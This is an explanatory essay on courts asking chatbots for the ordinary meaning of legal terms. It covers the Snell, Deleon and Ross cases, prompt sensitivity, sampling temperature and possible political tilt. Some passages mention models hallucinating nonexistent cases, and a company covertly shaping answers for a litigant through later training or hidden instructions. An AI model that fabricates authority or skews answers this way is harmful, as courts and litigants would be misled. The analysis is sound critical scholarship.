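# Large language models as readers of statutes, and whether their readings tilt politically

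## Ordinary meaning, and how a language model produces an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chatbots that run on LLMs. Since 2024, some American judges and legal scholars have asked chatbots what the words of statutes, sentencing rules and contracts ordinarily mean. For instance, Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit asked about "landscaping" in an insurance policy and "physically restrained" in the federal sentencing guidelines.

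Supporters of the practice hope for cheap, neutral evidence of how people use words. Critics worry that the answer changes with the wording of the question, and that a model's political leaning shapes its reading of the law. Several groups of researchers have run experiments to test both concerns.

### Why courts ask for the ordinary meaning

The ordinary meaning of a word or phrase in a legal text is what it would convey to ordinary speakers of the language. American courts look for it largely because of the view that Congress makes the statute and judges act as its faithful agents. Brannon (2023) calls this view legislative supremacy in *Statutory Interpretation*, a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress. If Congress mostly uses common words the way everyone else does, a judge who reads them that way stays close to what Congress enacted, and the people who have to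 obey the statute can read it too. So courts presume that a term the statute does not define has its everyday sense, unless the context shows that it is a technical term. All nine justices on the Supreme Court in early 2023 had invoked this rule in an opinion.

Agreement on the rule gives a judge little help when it is unclear whether a word covers a case. Lawyers have argued for decades over an imaginary ban, "no vehicles in the park". It covers cars, but Pruss and Allen (2025) point out in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that a baby stroller also fits one dictionary definition of "vehicle" (a means of carrying or transporting something), though few people would call it one in a park. The lawmakers usually had no view on the case before the court, because nobody thought of it. Judges therefore ask how a reasonable person would understand the words, rather than what the real legislators meant,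 but they disagree about which reasonable person to consider.

Textualism holds that judges should apply the meaning of the enacted words rather than the aims of those who enacted them. To find that meaning, a textualist asks what a reasonable English speaker would convey with the disputed words. Purposivism holds that judges should read a statute to carry out its purpose, which a purposivist identifies by asking what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve.

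Brannon's worked example is *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2006. Parents had won a suit against a school district under the federal statute on the education of children with disabilities, which let a court award winning parents "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". They also wanted to recover what they had paid an expert. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, ruled against them because the text covered attorneys' fees and did not suggest that expert fees were included. He held that arguments from the statute's goals and its history in Congress could not overcome clear words. Justice Breyer dissented, arguing that Congress had said during the bill's passage that "costs" would include expert fees, and that paying them served the statute's basic purpose of guaranteeing these children a good public education. He conceded that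 his reading was "linguistically the less natural" but thought it "legislatively the more likely".

The question judges ask chatbots is essentially a textualist's question. A chatbot that reports how people use the phrase "attorneys' fees" could support Alito's step in the argument, but it could neither support nor undermine Breyer's, because he had already granted the point about language.

Ordinary meaning also matters to judges who are not textualists. Most modern purposivists start from the text and treat it as a limit. Justice Kagan said in 2015 that "we're all textualists now", though she took it back in a 2022 dissent. Textualists also look at context. In *Yates v. United States*, the Court considered whether a fish was a "tangible object" under a federal criminal statute. The lead opinion accepted that a fish is an object and tangible, but held that it fell outside the provision,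 which dealt with financial fraud.

### The older sources of evidence

If ordinary meaning is at least partly a fact about language, a judge needs evidence of it. The easiest source to consult is the judge's own intuition. In a case about what it means to "use" a firearm, Justice Scalia argued in dissent that someone who asks "Do you use a cane?" wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you display your grandfather's in the hall. The example is persuasive, but Scalia chose it himself. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) cite experiments on another weakness of intuition, the false consensus bias, in which people overestimate how many others read a text the way they do.

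Dictionaries give judges evidence beyond their own intuition, but someone still has to choose the dictionary and the definition. Corpus linguistics, which means searching collections of text to see how often writers use a word in each sense, also requires choosing a collection, a search and a way to sort the results. Pruss and Allen describe a 2022 case in which a federal judge in Florida used both methods and struck down the government's mask mandate for public transportation, which depended on the word "sanitation". She found two senses in dictionaries, actively cleaning something and keeping something clean, and held that masks could fit only the second. She then searched a text collection and found that the cleaning sense was more common. Scholars who later ran their own analyses came to the opposite conclusion. The more common sense of a word isn't necessarily the one that fits a public-health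 statute.

One way to find the ordinary meaning of a phrase is to survey people. Chief Justice Roberts once wondered during oral argument whether the most useful approach would be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. In *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024), a sentencing case about a list of the form "does not have A, B, and C", a group of professors submitted a survey on sentences of that form. Justice Barrett brought it up at argument, and Justice Gorsuch cited it in his dissent. Whoever writes a survey question has discretion over how much of the surrounding story respondents see, and that choice can decide the result.

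In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), two textualists read the same words in opposite ways. The question was whether a 1964 ban on discrimination "because of" a person's "sex" protects workers whom an employer fires for being gay or transgender. Justice Gorsuch held that it does, because the employer would not have objected to the same trait in a person of the other sex. Justice Alito replied that if Americans had been surveyed in 1964, hardly any would have agreed. Polling could not have settled the dispute, because Gorsuch could accept Alito's claim and keep his conclusion. They disagreed about whether public attitudes in 1964 are part of the words' context.

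### The constraint hypothesis

Textualists claim that their method is accurate, and also that a fixed method of interpretation limits the influence of a judge's political preferences. The second claim is called the constraint hypothesis. Scalia warned that judges who search for unexpressed intentions will in fact "pursue their own objectives and desires". Judge Frank Easterbrook, another leading textualist, argued that each move from the text toward the legislators' intent increases a judge's discretion and therefore power. Scalia's method did look fixed. *Textualism's Defining Moment* (Eskridge, Slocum and Tobia, 2023) describes it as a search for the meaning that an ordinary person would have understood at the time of enactment, under standard rules of semantics, definitions and grammar.

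Brannon also reports the purposivists' reply that evidence of Congress's purpose can constrain a judge more than the text alone, because the text often has several possible readings and leaves the judge to choose. Some critics go further and say that "ordinary meaning" can be a cover for policy preferences. These are claims about how judges behave, so examples like the mask case can illustrate them, but settling them would require evidence from many judges and decisions.

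Chatbots appealed to people who wanted the hypothesis to be true because developers train LLMs on far more text than any judge could read, and anyone can type in a question without knowing corpus linguistics. Newsom thought chatbots were probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries, at least when judges disclose how they did the research. Pruss and Allen accept that rulings might well become more consistent if every judge had to give the same model the same prompt (the text given to a model, including the question and any instructions). But they object that discretion would move from judges to the training data and the design decisions of engineers at OpenAI or Google.

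The constraint hypothesis survives this objection in one sense, because requiring judges to use a particular prompt and model would restrain them. But it would restrain them even if the model's readings consistently favored one political party, so restraint on judges is a poor test of whether the model is neutral. If the prompt is not compulsory, judges still write the question and may not be restrained.

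### From training text to an answer

Waldon and colleagues, a team of linguists, computer scientists and a law professor, explain step by step how a language model works. A model begins as a network of random numbers, called weights, and its first predictions are useless. In pretraining, developers run text through it and adjust the weights so that it predicts the next word better. A large model has billions of weights and is trained on trillions of examples. After pretraining, it can assign a probability to each possible next word in any text (strictly, each token, which is a word or a piece of one). After "For a long time I went to bed", "early" should get a high probability and "crackers" a low one.

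A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Waldon and colleagues asked davinci-002, an older OpenAI model of this kind, for a haiku about the Georgetown football team. It returned a line offering winning contributors a free pass to the next game, as if the request had come from a competition notice. GPT-4o wrote a haiku when given the same request. Much of the difference comes from instruction tuning, which is further training on many pairs of requests and suitable responses that teaches a model to follow requests and answer questions.

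Developers then usually add preference training. People, or other programs, rate sample answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The developer decides what the raters should reward, such as helpfulness or safety, which is not the same as faithfulness to everyday usage. The raters can also be wrong about language. In a public dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, Waldon and colleagues found an answer that offered "Ring, Wing, King, and Stung" as rhymes for "flung". Raters gave it 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness. A few bad entries are weak evidence about a finished model, and Waldon and colleagues admit that they looked at a limited number of examples. But a judge who uses a commercial chatbot can't inspect its training data to see whether it is better.

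When a user types a question, the provider adds hidden instructions before it, called a system prompt, which it can change without telling anyone. The model also receives earlier messages in the conversation, and in 2025 ChatGPT by default also drew on the user's previous conversations. The model computes its probabilities from all of this text. To a person, "yes or no" and "no or yes" are the same question, but they are different inputs to the network and can produce different probabilities. Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's answer caused by a change in wording or format that leaves the question's meaning the same.

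In the last step, the software draws one word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next word, until the answer is complete. If "yes" has a probability of 60 percent and "no" has 40, a plain draw gives "no" two times in five. A setting called temperature changes these odds. At 1, the draw follows the probabilities as they are, and lower values favor the most likely word. At 0.2, by the standard formula, the probability of "yes" rises to about 88 percent. A second setting, the seed, fixes the random draw, so that another researcher with the same model and settings can get the same output. That output may still be untypical. Ordinary chatbot users may have no access to either setting.

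The legal scholar Thomas Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert showed the size of the effect in 2024 by putting one of Newsom's landscaping questions to ChatGPT 100 times. According to Waldon and colleagues, ChatGPT answered "yes" 68 times, said 18 times that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and said 14 times that it could be under certain conditions. It never gave a flat "no". So the answers here varied in firmness, which is a milder problem than a reversal but still matters to a judge who asks once and quotes the reply.

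Researchers can avoid the randomness of sampling by reading a model's probabilities directly. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer probability, which is the probability a model gives to "yes" or "no" as the next word. This removes chance, but wording and training still affect the answer, and the answer still isn't a summary of how people write. In 2023, Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy found that language models generally gave grammatical sentences a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, yet could give a conflicting verdict when asked whether a sentence was good English. So a model's answer to a question about a word can differ from how the model handles that word.

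### Unstable, inaccurate, tilted

Purushothama and colleagues argue that an LLM should be used in this work only if its judgments stay consistent when the question changes form and are close to those of lay readers. Political tilt is a separate problem, and an invented example helps distinguish the three.

Suppose a state statute gives sick pay to every "employee", and ten disputes arise over whether a worker, such as a driver who takes jobs through an app, counts as one. Assume, crudely, that the left always wants the worker to win and the right always wants the firm to win. In a survey of ordinary speakers, 70 percent side with the worker in five disputes and 30 percent do in the other five.

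Model A gives the driver 95 percent when the question ends in "yes or no" and 45 percent when it ends in "no or yes". The average, 70 percent, matches the public's figure in the survey, as do the averages over wordings in the other nine disputes. Over many wordings, Model A is accurate and shows no bias toward either side, but it is unstable, so a judge who asks once gets a result that depends on word order.

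Model B gives the same figures however the question is worded. In four disputes, its figures favor the party that most people would rule against. That party is the worker in two disputes and the firm in the other two, and the margins are equal. Model B is therefore inaccurate, but it is stable and favors neither side overall.

Model C is just as steady, and it sides with the majority in all ten disputes, so it would get a perfect score on a test that counts correct verdicts. But its percentage for the worker is always ten points too high, 80 where the public is at 70 and 40 where the public is at 30. This consistent error in the worker's favor is tilt. It also makes the percentages inaccurate, though the verdicts in these ten disputes don't show that. In a closer dispute, with the public at 45 percent for the worker, the same error would put Model C at 55 percent, and it would side with the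 worker against the majority.

The faults also need different tests. A researcher can detect instability just by rewording the question. To detect inaccuracy, the researcher must compare the model's answers with survey answers from ordinary people. To detect tilt, the researcher must also know which result each political side prefers and check whether the errors favor one side. A model whose readings favor workers because the surveyed public also favors them is not tilted in this sense. Pruss and Allen would object that such a model still presents the majority's biases as objective meaning, but the same objection applies to a poll of 100 ordinary speakers.

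## Judges who asked chatbots: Snell, Deleon and Ross

Judge Newsom first asked chatbots about an insurance policy in Snell, which the Eleventh Circuit decided in May 2024. He asked them about a phrase from the federal sentencing guidelines in Deleon, which the court decided that September. In February 2025, judges on the highest local court in Washington, D.C. used ChatGPT to argue about a dog in a hot car in Ross. No chatbot's answer decided any of these cases. Newsom printed his questions and the chatbots' answers, so anyone can check his argument against them.

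### A trampoline and the word "landscaping"

James Snell ran a landscaping business in Fairhope, Alabama. A family hired him to set a trampoline level with the ground in their backyard. He dug a pit, laid drains, built retaining walls, capped them with wood and lowered the trampoline in. A few years later a girl fell off it and hit her face on the wooden edge. Her father sued, and Snell asked his insurer to defend him. The insurer refused because the policy covered only injuries arising from listed operations, and the only one listed was "Insured performs landscaping".

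The policy did not define "landscaping". The trial court held that installing a trampoline fell outside the dictionary definitions of the word, including the ones Snell had offered. Both sides argued about the word again on appeal, but Judge Branch (2024), in *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company*, decided the case without settling its meaning. On his insurance application, Snell had answered "No" to a question about "any recreational or playground equipment construction or erection". Alabama's Supreme Court treats an application as part of the policy, so Snell had disclaimed the work he now wanted covered. He lost even assuming that "landscaping" was ambiguous and should be read in his favor.

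Newsom joined that opinion in full, but his concurrence describes the hours he had spent on the meaning of "landscaping" before the panel settled on the application. He found no single test in the dictionaries. If landscaping has to involve natural things, a garden walkway doesn't count, which seemed wrong to him. If it has to be for looks, neither does regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, a job Newsom had once done and thought of as landscaping. Photographs of Snell's pit made him feel that this wasn't landscaping, but he couldn't say why and he distrusted the feeling. More or less as a joke, he wondered aloud what ChatGPT would make of it, and a law clerk typed in "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?"

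Newsom used a direct query, which asks a chatbot outright for the ordinary meaning of a term. ChatGPT defined landscaping as altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included planting trees and installing paths, fences and water features. Newsom found this sensible, but he worried because it matched what he already thought, so he asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is "landscaping". ChatGPT answered that it can be considered a part of landscaping. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, gave a similar general definition but no definite answer on the trampoline. It said that a broad definition would include the trampoline, that a narrower one about plants would not, and that the question was "a matter of opinion".

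Newsom wrote that both models' answers indicated that Snell's work "just might be landscaping", which is a generous reading of Bard's. His summary also lists the pit, the retaining wall and the wooden cap, but he hadn't mentioned them in the question he typed. They mattered because the girl had hit the cap. The most useful line for Snell's lawyers was probably in Bard's general definition, which gave building a retaining wall as an example of landscaping.

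Newsom recorded neither the date of these queries nor the version of ChatGPT, and Google had replaced Bard with Gemini by the time the opinion came out, so nobody can rerun the exchange. When Lee and Egbert later repeated the trampoline question, about a third of ChatGPT's answers included some qualification, unlike the single "yes" Newsom received.

### Newsom's reasons for asking

Newsom considered the training data the best reason to consult a model. Ordinary meaning depends on how people use words, and developers train models on a huge number of examples of that use. He cited an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned from 400 to 500 billion words, which he took to range from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads. For "landscaping", he expected the data to include contractors' websites, DIY pages, news stories, advertisements and online chatter. He inferred that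 a model trained on such text should be able to predict how ordinary people use the word. Both of his concurrences depend mainly on this inference, which the last part of this section tests.

Newsom also argued that models handle context and are cheap. They can tell the bat in an attic from the bat in a baseball player's hands, while a dictionary lists both senses and leaves the reader to choose. His queries were free, while the online *Oxford English Dictionary* requires a subscription, and citizens can use the same chatbots that judges do.

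Newsom's argument about transparency is less convincing. He recommended that anyone who consults a chatbot publish every question and answer, as he did. That would be an improvement, since judges tend to pick one dictionary definition over another without explaining why, but it reveals only the judge's half of the process. Merriam-Webster's editors explain how they mark up published texts, collect them in a database of more than 70 million words and write definitions from the results. Newsom conceded that he did not know exactly what AI companies train their models on, and he could not have learned from his queries how later training had shaped the answers.

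Newsom also preferred chatbots to the other empirical methods. He thought surveys were wildly impractical for a working judge. He repeated the criticism that the people who compile text collections for corpus linguistics have too much discretion over what goes in, and he did not think LLMs necessarily carry the same risk. His own footnote suggests that they do. Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a large sample of web pages, and Newsom noted that AI companies refine it further before training, which means someone at the company decides what to keep.

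### The objections he considered

Newsom counted hallucination among the most serious objections. A model hallucinates when it generates false statements, such as the nonexistent cases that one lawyer copied from ChatGPT into a brief. Newsom replied that the technology was improving fast, that human lawyers also mislead courts, and that hallucination is a greater danger when someone asks a specific question than when they ask for a general meaning. But hallucination could easily be more dangerous in answers about general meaning, because anyone with a legal database can find out in a minute that a case doesn't exist, while a slightly too broad definition looks just like a good one and there is no database to check it against.

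Newsom also took seriously the concern that people in poorer communities, perhaps disproportionately minorities and people in rural areas, have less internet access and so contribute less to the training text. He thought this was a flaw to fix, but not a fatal one, because companies also train on digitized print, and dictionaries rely on print too. An example in a footnote should have bothered him more. When he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", it gave only the sled. His Merriam-Webster dictionary also had "stocking cap", which it marked as chiefly Southern and Midland. Newsom's court covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, so the chatbot had missed the sense that many people in his own region would think of first. He concluded that users might need to adjust their queries for context, but a judge who doesn't already know about the other meaning may not realize the query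 needs adjusting.

Newsom thought judges and lawyers might manipulate the results by trying different models and wordings until they get the answer they want, but that they can do the same with dictionaries, and that disclosure makes it harder. Litigants might try to plant text in the training data, but he thought it almost inconceivable that anyone could secretly add enough to shift a model trained on hundreds of billions of words. If an AI company is a party, a judge can check its model against a competitor's.

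Disclosure only helps if judges also report the queries that didn't work out. In *Extraordinary Meaning*, a law-review note about Newsom's two concurrences, Miller proposes a stricter remedy that would make judges register a research plan in advance. This would prevent them from quietly trying a dozen wordings and reporting only the last. Miller would also standardize the models judges use and have judges export the results so that others can verify them.

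Finally, Newsom addressed the fear of "robo judges". He said emphatically that no judge should ask a chatbot what a word means, apply the answer mechanically and enter judgment. He wanted judges to treat chatbot answers as one more piece of evidence, alongside dictionaries and the usual rules for reading sentences.

### His advice on prompts

Newsom called his own questions a clumsy first attempt and gave four pieces of advice to anyone who follows him.

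One was to ask the general question ("What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?") and leave out the trampoline. He thought a model, like a dictionary, works best for describing usage, not for applying a meaning to particular facts. This sensibly keeps the decision with the judge, but it gives up much of what made the chatbot attractive. Newsom had gone to ChatGPT because the dictionaries left him without a test for hard cases. ChatGPT's general definition includes "other elements" that enhance an outdoor space, so a judge who reads it still has to decide whether a trampoline is one of them.

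Newsom also advised users to try several wordings, because research had indicated that answers can vary with the prompt, and to report the full range of results from more than one model. He also advised them to measure confidence, either by asking the model for a confidence level or by asking the same question many times, such as whether a trampoline is landscaping, and counting how often the answer is yes.

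Textualists give words the meaning they had when the text was adopted. Snell's policy dated from 2017, so this wasn't a problem there, but many cases depend on what a word meant in 1787, 1868 or 1964. Newsom asked engineers to find a way to limit a query to a particular period, if one didn't already exist.

### Thirty answers about "physically restrained"

Joseph Deleon asked a convenience-store cashier for cigarettes, handed over $10, and drew a gun when the register opened. The cashier gave him the cash and $40 worth of stamps. Deleon never touched the cashier, as far as the record shows, and the robbery took about a minute. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's guidelines add two levels to the seriousness of a robbery "if any person was physically restrained" to help the robber commit it or escape. The trial judge added the two levels.

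Judge Rosenbaum wrote the opinion upholding that decision in *United States v. Deleon* (2024) because earlier Eleventh Circuit cases bound the panel. Those cases had applied the provision whenever a robber left the victim "no alternative but compliance". In a separate concurrence, she wrote that the decision was wrong and that, without those precedents, she would have held that pointing a gun at someone does not physically restrain them. She looked up "restrain" (to restrict, limit or confine) and "physically" (with regard to the body, or by bodily means) and combined the definitions. She reasoned that if fear were enough, the word "physically" would add nothing. She counted at least five federal appeals courts that require something more physical than a pointed gun and a command, and four besides her own that read the provision more broadly.

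Newsom agreed with her about both the precedent and the text. He was interested in "physically restrained" because no reputable dictionary he knew of defines the whole phrase. In his view, combining the definitions of the separate words works for that phrase but fails for "white noise", where it would produce a loud outcry the color of snow. Models learn from whole sentences, and they can distinguish a teacher who passed out the assignments from a teacher who passed out on the floor. This advantage over dictionaries is a better argument for consulting models than most of those in *Snell*.

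Newsom asked ChatGPT and then Claude for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". When he asked Claude again, the answer was shorter and used different examples. This unsettled him, since a printed dictionary doesn't change its definition within a few seconds. On August 9, 2024, he ran what he called a "humble little mini-experiment", asking the free versions of three chatbots the same question ten times each, in a new chat each time. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all now old.

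The thirty answers differ in length and in their examples, but they share the same main idea. Every answer from ChatGPT and Claude contains "physical force", "physical means" or "physical barriers", and Gemini's answers repeatedly mention holding, tying and locking. Newsom called this the "common core" of the answers. He also came to see the small differences as a good sign, because they resembled the variation in everyday speech. He reasoned that if every speaker of American English were asked what "physically restrained" means, their answers would also differ in their details but have a common core, which he took to be the ordinary meaning.

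Newsom's own account of why chatbots vary their answers reveals a problem with this comparison. He correctly attributes the variation to the temperature setting. When a clerk set it to zero in Playground, a paid OpenAI tool, they got what he regarded as closer to the model's best guess. Variation between people on the street reflects differences in how they understand a phrase, but a company can turn a model's variation up or down without any change in how anyone speaks English. Ten answers from one model are more like ten interviews with the same person, who rephrases a little each time. All ten of Gemini's answers begin with the same sentence.

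Miller asked Playground for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" at three temperature settings. At zero, two answers were almost identical. At 1, the default, the definition was much the same but added a remark about maintaining outdoor spaces. At 2, the maximum, the answer began sensibly but turned to gibberish in its second sentence, which is not evidence that English speakers are deeply divided about the word's meaning.

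Asking ten times is still better than asking once. If Claude had said in three answers out of ten that a threat can be a physical restraint, Newsom would have learned not to rely on it. But although he had advised users in *Snell* to try different prompts, he used only one wording in *Deleon*. The thirty answers therefore show how much responses vary through random sampling, but not how much they vary with the wording of the prompt, which later researchers tested with thousands of rewordings.

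The answers also agree that a person in handcuffs is physically restrained, but nobody in the case disputed that. The dispute was about a gun, and none of the thirty answers mentions a gun or a threat. The closest is Claude's tenth answer, which contrasts physical restraint with "verbal commands or legal restrictions". The Playground answer at temperature zero similarly ruled out "verbal commands or psychological tactics". Newsom inferred from the answers' emphasis on force and objects that Deleon's conduct fell outside the phrase. That's fair, but a prosecutor could point to the many answers that count confining someone to a space as physical restraint and argue, almost exactly as the trial judge had, that the gun confined the cashier to the spot behind the counter.

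The variation among Claude's answers would have mattered more in a slightly different robbery. Some courts have applied the provision to robbers who pointed guns and also stood in front of the exit. Four of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint. The other six don't, though some of them mention barriers or objects that block movement. Going by this small sample, a judge who asked Claude once about such a case would have had a 40 percent chance of getting the example that supports the longer sentence.

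### Does it matter that neither text was a statute?

Newsom's concurrences interpreted a landscaper's insurance contract in *Snell* and a sentencing guideline in *Deleon*. Neither text was a statute passed by Congress, although people often discuss his proposal as one about statutes.

It makes little difference to Newsom's central argument whether "landscaping" appears in an insurance policy or an act of Congress. If a chatbot's answers are good evidence of how people use the word, they are good evidence in both cases. Newsom relies on a treatise in which Justice Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner write that the same ordinary-meaning rule governs constitutions, statutes, rules and private documents. Rosenbaum likewise read the guideline with what her court calls the traditional tools of statutory interpretation.

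But judges can use the evidence for different purposes. The court in *Snell* was willing to assume that "landscaping" was ambiguous and to read it in the policyholder's favor. Bard's answer that the question was a matter of opinion would then have been quite helpful to Snell, if not for his insurance application. A judge reading a civil statute usually has no such tiebreaker and must choose a meaning, so an answer of "it depends" is much less useful.

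The meaning of "physically restrained" has probably not changed much since the Eleventh Circuit first construed the phrase in 1994. Many federal statutes are far older, so their words have had more time to change meaning. Newsom saw this difficulty, but neither of his cases made him deal with it. *Snell* also shows how much a question about a single word leaves out. A box on a form decided the case, and nobody had told the chatbots about the form. A definition or exception twenty sections away in a statute may likewise decide a case.

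### A dog in a hot car

*Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025) involved a District of Columbia criminal statute, but the chatbot queries were not about the meaning of its words. On a 98-degree day in September 2023, Niya Ross left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car and was gone for about an hour and twenty minutes. A passerby heard barking and called for help, and firefighters got Cinnamon out after about forty minutes. A trial judge convicted Ross of animal cruelty for failing to give the dog proper protection from the weather.

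Judge Shanker, writing for himself and Judge Howard, reversed. The prosecution had not shown how hot the car was, all four windows were open a few inches, and video seemed to show the car in the shade. The animal control officer had testified that Cinnamon "looked fine". The government argued that everyone knows a dog would suffer in such a car, but the majority held that common knowledge can't fill evidentiary gaps in a criminal case. Judge Deahl dissented. He thought most people would convict on the bare facts, and he saw only minimal shade.

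According to the National Law Review, Deahl sought support from ChatGPT by asking whether leaving a dog for eighty minutes in a car in 98-degree heat created, beyond a reasonable doubt, "a plain and strong likelihood" of harm. It answered, "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt", and elaborated at length. Law360's *District Of Columbia Judges Debate AI In Opinion Nixing Animal Cruelty Conviction* (2025) adds that Deahl noted ChatGPT could distinguish this danger from the danger of leaving a dog outside on a cold day, and argued that a fact finder could use the same common sense.

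Shanker replied in a footnote with his own ChatGPT query. In an earlier case, *Long*, the court had held that a jury could not find beyond a reasonable doubt that a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid was worth at least $1,000 without evidence such as its mileage or the price the owner had paid. Shanker asked what a clean, working 2002 Intrepid would have been worth in 2012, and ChatGPT estimated $3,000 to $5,000. If judges relied on ChatGPT's confidence, *Long* would have been decided the other way. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Shanker asked for a price, whereas Deahl asked about proof. The National Law Review describes a ChatGPT answer about the car that did address proof and came close to the holding in *Long*. According to that answer, the car was likely worth more than $1,000, but whether this was so beyond a reasonable doubt depended on other factors.

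Deahl's question, as the National Law Review quotes it, leaves out the shade and the open windows, which were the majority's main reasons for doubt. Shanker could have objected that ChatGPT was answering a question about a generic hot car, when the judges disagreed about whether this car was one.

Shanker and colleagues note that both the majority and the dissent doubted whether ChatGPT is a good proxy for common knowledge. A model trained on veterinary advice as well as small talk can answer correctly about heatstroke in dogs, but it can also give the boiling point of lead, so a correct answer doesn't show that the fact is common knowledge. Word meaning raises a similar problem, since a model can know a specialist's sense of a word that few ordinary speakers would recognize.

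Judge Howard wrote separately to discuss AI in the courts, because this was his court's first published exchange on it. He had little concern about how his colleagues had used the tool, since each had used it to think about the case and neither had handed over the decision. He worried more about confidentiality. His court announces which judges will hear a case only a week before argument, so a judge who uploads the briefs to a chatbot earlier than that could reveal the panel to anyone with access to the company's data. General questions, such as Deahl's about dogs and cars or one about "landscaping", carry no such risk.

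### From training data to ordinary usage

LawProse's *Judge Kevin Newsom’s Arresting Candor in a Momentous Opinion*, from the website of Bryan Garner, the lexicographer Newsom cites, supports Newsom's main inference. It argues that chatbots might make a better "person on the street" than any one person could, because they aggregate so much writing. The idea is attractive because a model has learned from the habits of millions of people.

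A model's training data doesn't represent people equally. Somebody who writes a thousand web pages about landscaping has a thousand times the influence of somebody who writes one, and somebody who only talks about it has none. Many of those who write about landscaping are businesses that sell it, and they have good reason to use the term broadly. Their ordinary advertising can skew the data even if, as Newsom thought, there is little reason to worry that people manipulate their words to do so. Bard's answer about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" also mentions hiring a professional company and how the cost varies with the size of the project, which sounds a lot like a contractor's website.

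The more serious gap is between what a model has learned and what it answers. Training text includes both ordinary uses of words and explanations of them, in dictionaries, encyclopedias, style guides and forum arguments. A request for the ordinary meaning of a term looks like a request for an explanation, so the model may well respond with a version of the explanations it has seen. The billions of ordinary uses that impressed Newsom would then have little to do with the answer.

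Newsom cites *Nix v. Hedden* (1893) for the idea of "common language". In that case, the Supreme Court held that tomatoes were vegetables for tariff purposes because people treat them as vegetables at the table, even though botanists call them fruit. The internet is full of recipes that use tomatoes as vegetables and of people explaining that a tomato is really a fruit. A model trained on both could give either answer when a judge asks what a tomato is.

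The printed answers are some evidence that this happened with "landscaping". Snell's brief had quoted Wikipedia's definition, "any activity that modifies the visible features of an area of land". ChatGPT and Bard, which come from different companies, both defined landscaping using the words "the visible features of an area of land", a phrase few gardeners would use. The answers Miller got from Playground at temperature zero follow another source. They describe "adding ornamental features, and planting trees, shrubs, or flowers", while the *Oxford Dictionary of English*, as Newsom quotes it, has "adding ornamental features, or by planting trees and shrubs".

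This doesn't prove that the chatbots were paraphrasing Wikipedia and Oxford, since any two definitions of landscaping will probably mention trees, and nobody outside the companies can trace an answer back to its source. But if they were, Newsom had gone back to the kind of source he was trying to get beyond. Agreement between a chatbot and a dictionary would also be weak corroboration, like two newspapers running the same wire story. Newsom was reassured in *Deleon* when the models' answers matched the result of Rosenbaum's dictionary method.

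"Physically restrained" is a harder case for this criticism because, by Newsom's account, no dictionary had an entry for the phrase that a model could copy. Still, the answers don't look much like a survey of everyday speech. Sixteen of the twenty answers from ChatGPT and Claude mention healthcare or medical settings. One of ChatGPT's adds that physical restraint is "typically used as a last resort", which is about how hospitals and police should behave rather than what the phrase means. Institutions that restrain people often use the phrase in their rules, where it has a fairly specific sense involving straps and holds. The models may have picked up this professional usage and presented it as the ordinary one. If so, the answers could still be right, since ordinary people may use the phrase the same way, but the training-data argument would not be the reason.

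The answers also show signs of the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All ten of Claude's answers end with an offer to elaborate, and nine of Gemini's end with a similar offer. The offers are harmless in themselves, but they reflect that companies trained these models to help customers, not to report word usage. Hu and Levy's grammar results are another reason not to treat a model's answer about a word as a record of how the model uses it.

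Miller does not press any of this. He assumes from the start that LLMs give some insight into ordinary meaning, and he largely agrees with Newsom on the main inference. His objections are practical, and some are milder than they first appear. Judges can reduce the risk of hallucination, though not eliminate it, by asking repeatedly and comparing models. An answer drawn from modern text has almost no bearing on what a decades-old contract meant when the parties signed it, but dictionaries and text collections have limits here too, because publishers revise dictionaries infrequently and the collections contain less text as a researcher narrows the dates.

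Miller worries more than Newsom did about private control of chatbots. If an AI company is a party to the case, the judge can use a competitor's model. Miller is more troubled by a quiet deal between a company and a wealthy future litigant, especially since chatbots can generate corrupting text in large quantities. Newsom's reassurance that nobody could slip enough words into the training data doesn't apply if the company cooperates. The company wouldn't have to touch the original data either, since it can change a model's answers through later training or hidden instructions. There is no evidence that anyone did this in either of Newsom's cases. Miller concludes that judges can't currently reduce these practical problems enough to justify regularly using chatbots for interpretation, but expects some to use them anyway and therefore offers rules for doing it better.

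One of the proposals builds on the "common core". A judge would generate a large number of definitions and sort each one into categories by applying it first to simple facts and then to the basic context of the document. If Newsom had done this with his thirty answers, he would have had to decide whether each one covers a cashier at gunpoint, and he could have reported a count instead of an impression. This would make the reasoning easier to check, but no number of definitions would show whether they match how people speak.

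Checking whether a chatbot has captured a phrase's ordinary meaning requires asking people. Newsom said the ideal measure would be a survey of every living speaker of American English, but dismissed it as unrealistic. A survey of a few hundred would have been enough to show whether ChatGPT was roughly right about the trampoline, but neither of his experiments included any human answers.

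## Engel and McAdams: asking GPT what counts as a vehicle

Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, used ordinary people's survey answers as a benchmark for GPT's. They could do this because they chose a word that another scholar had already surveyed people about.

The word was "vehicle", from a ban on vehicles in the park that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined in 1958. Hart wondered whether the ban covered bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He concluded that a word has a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases".

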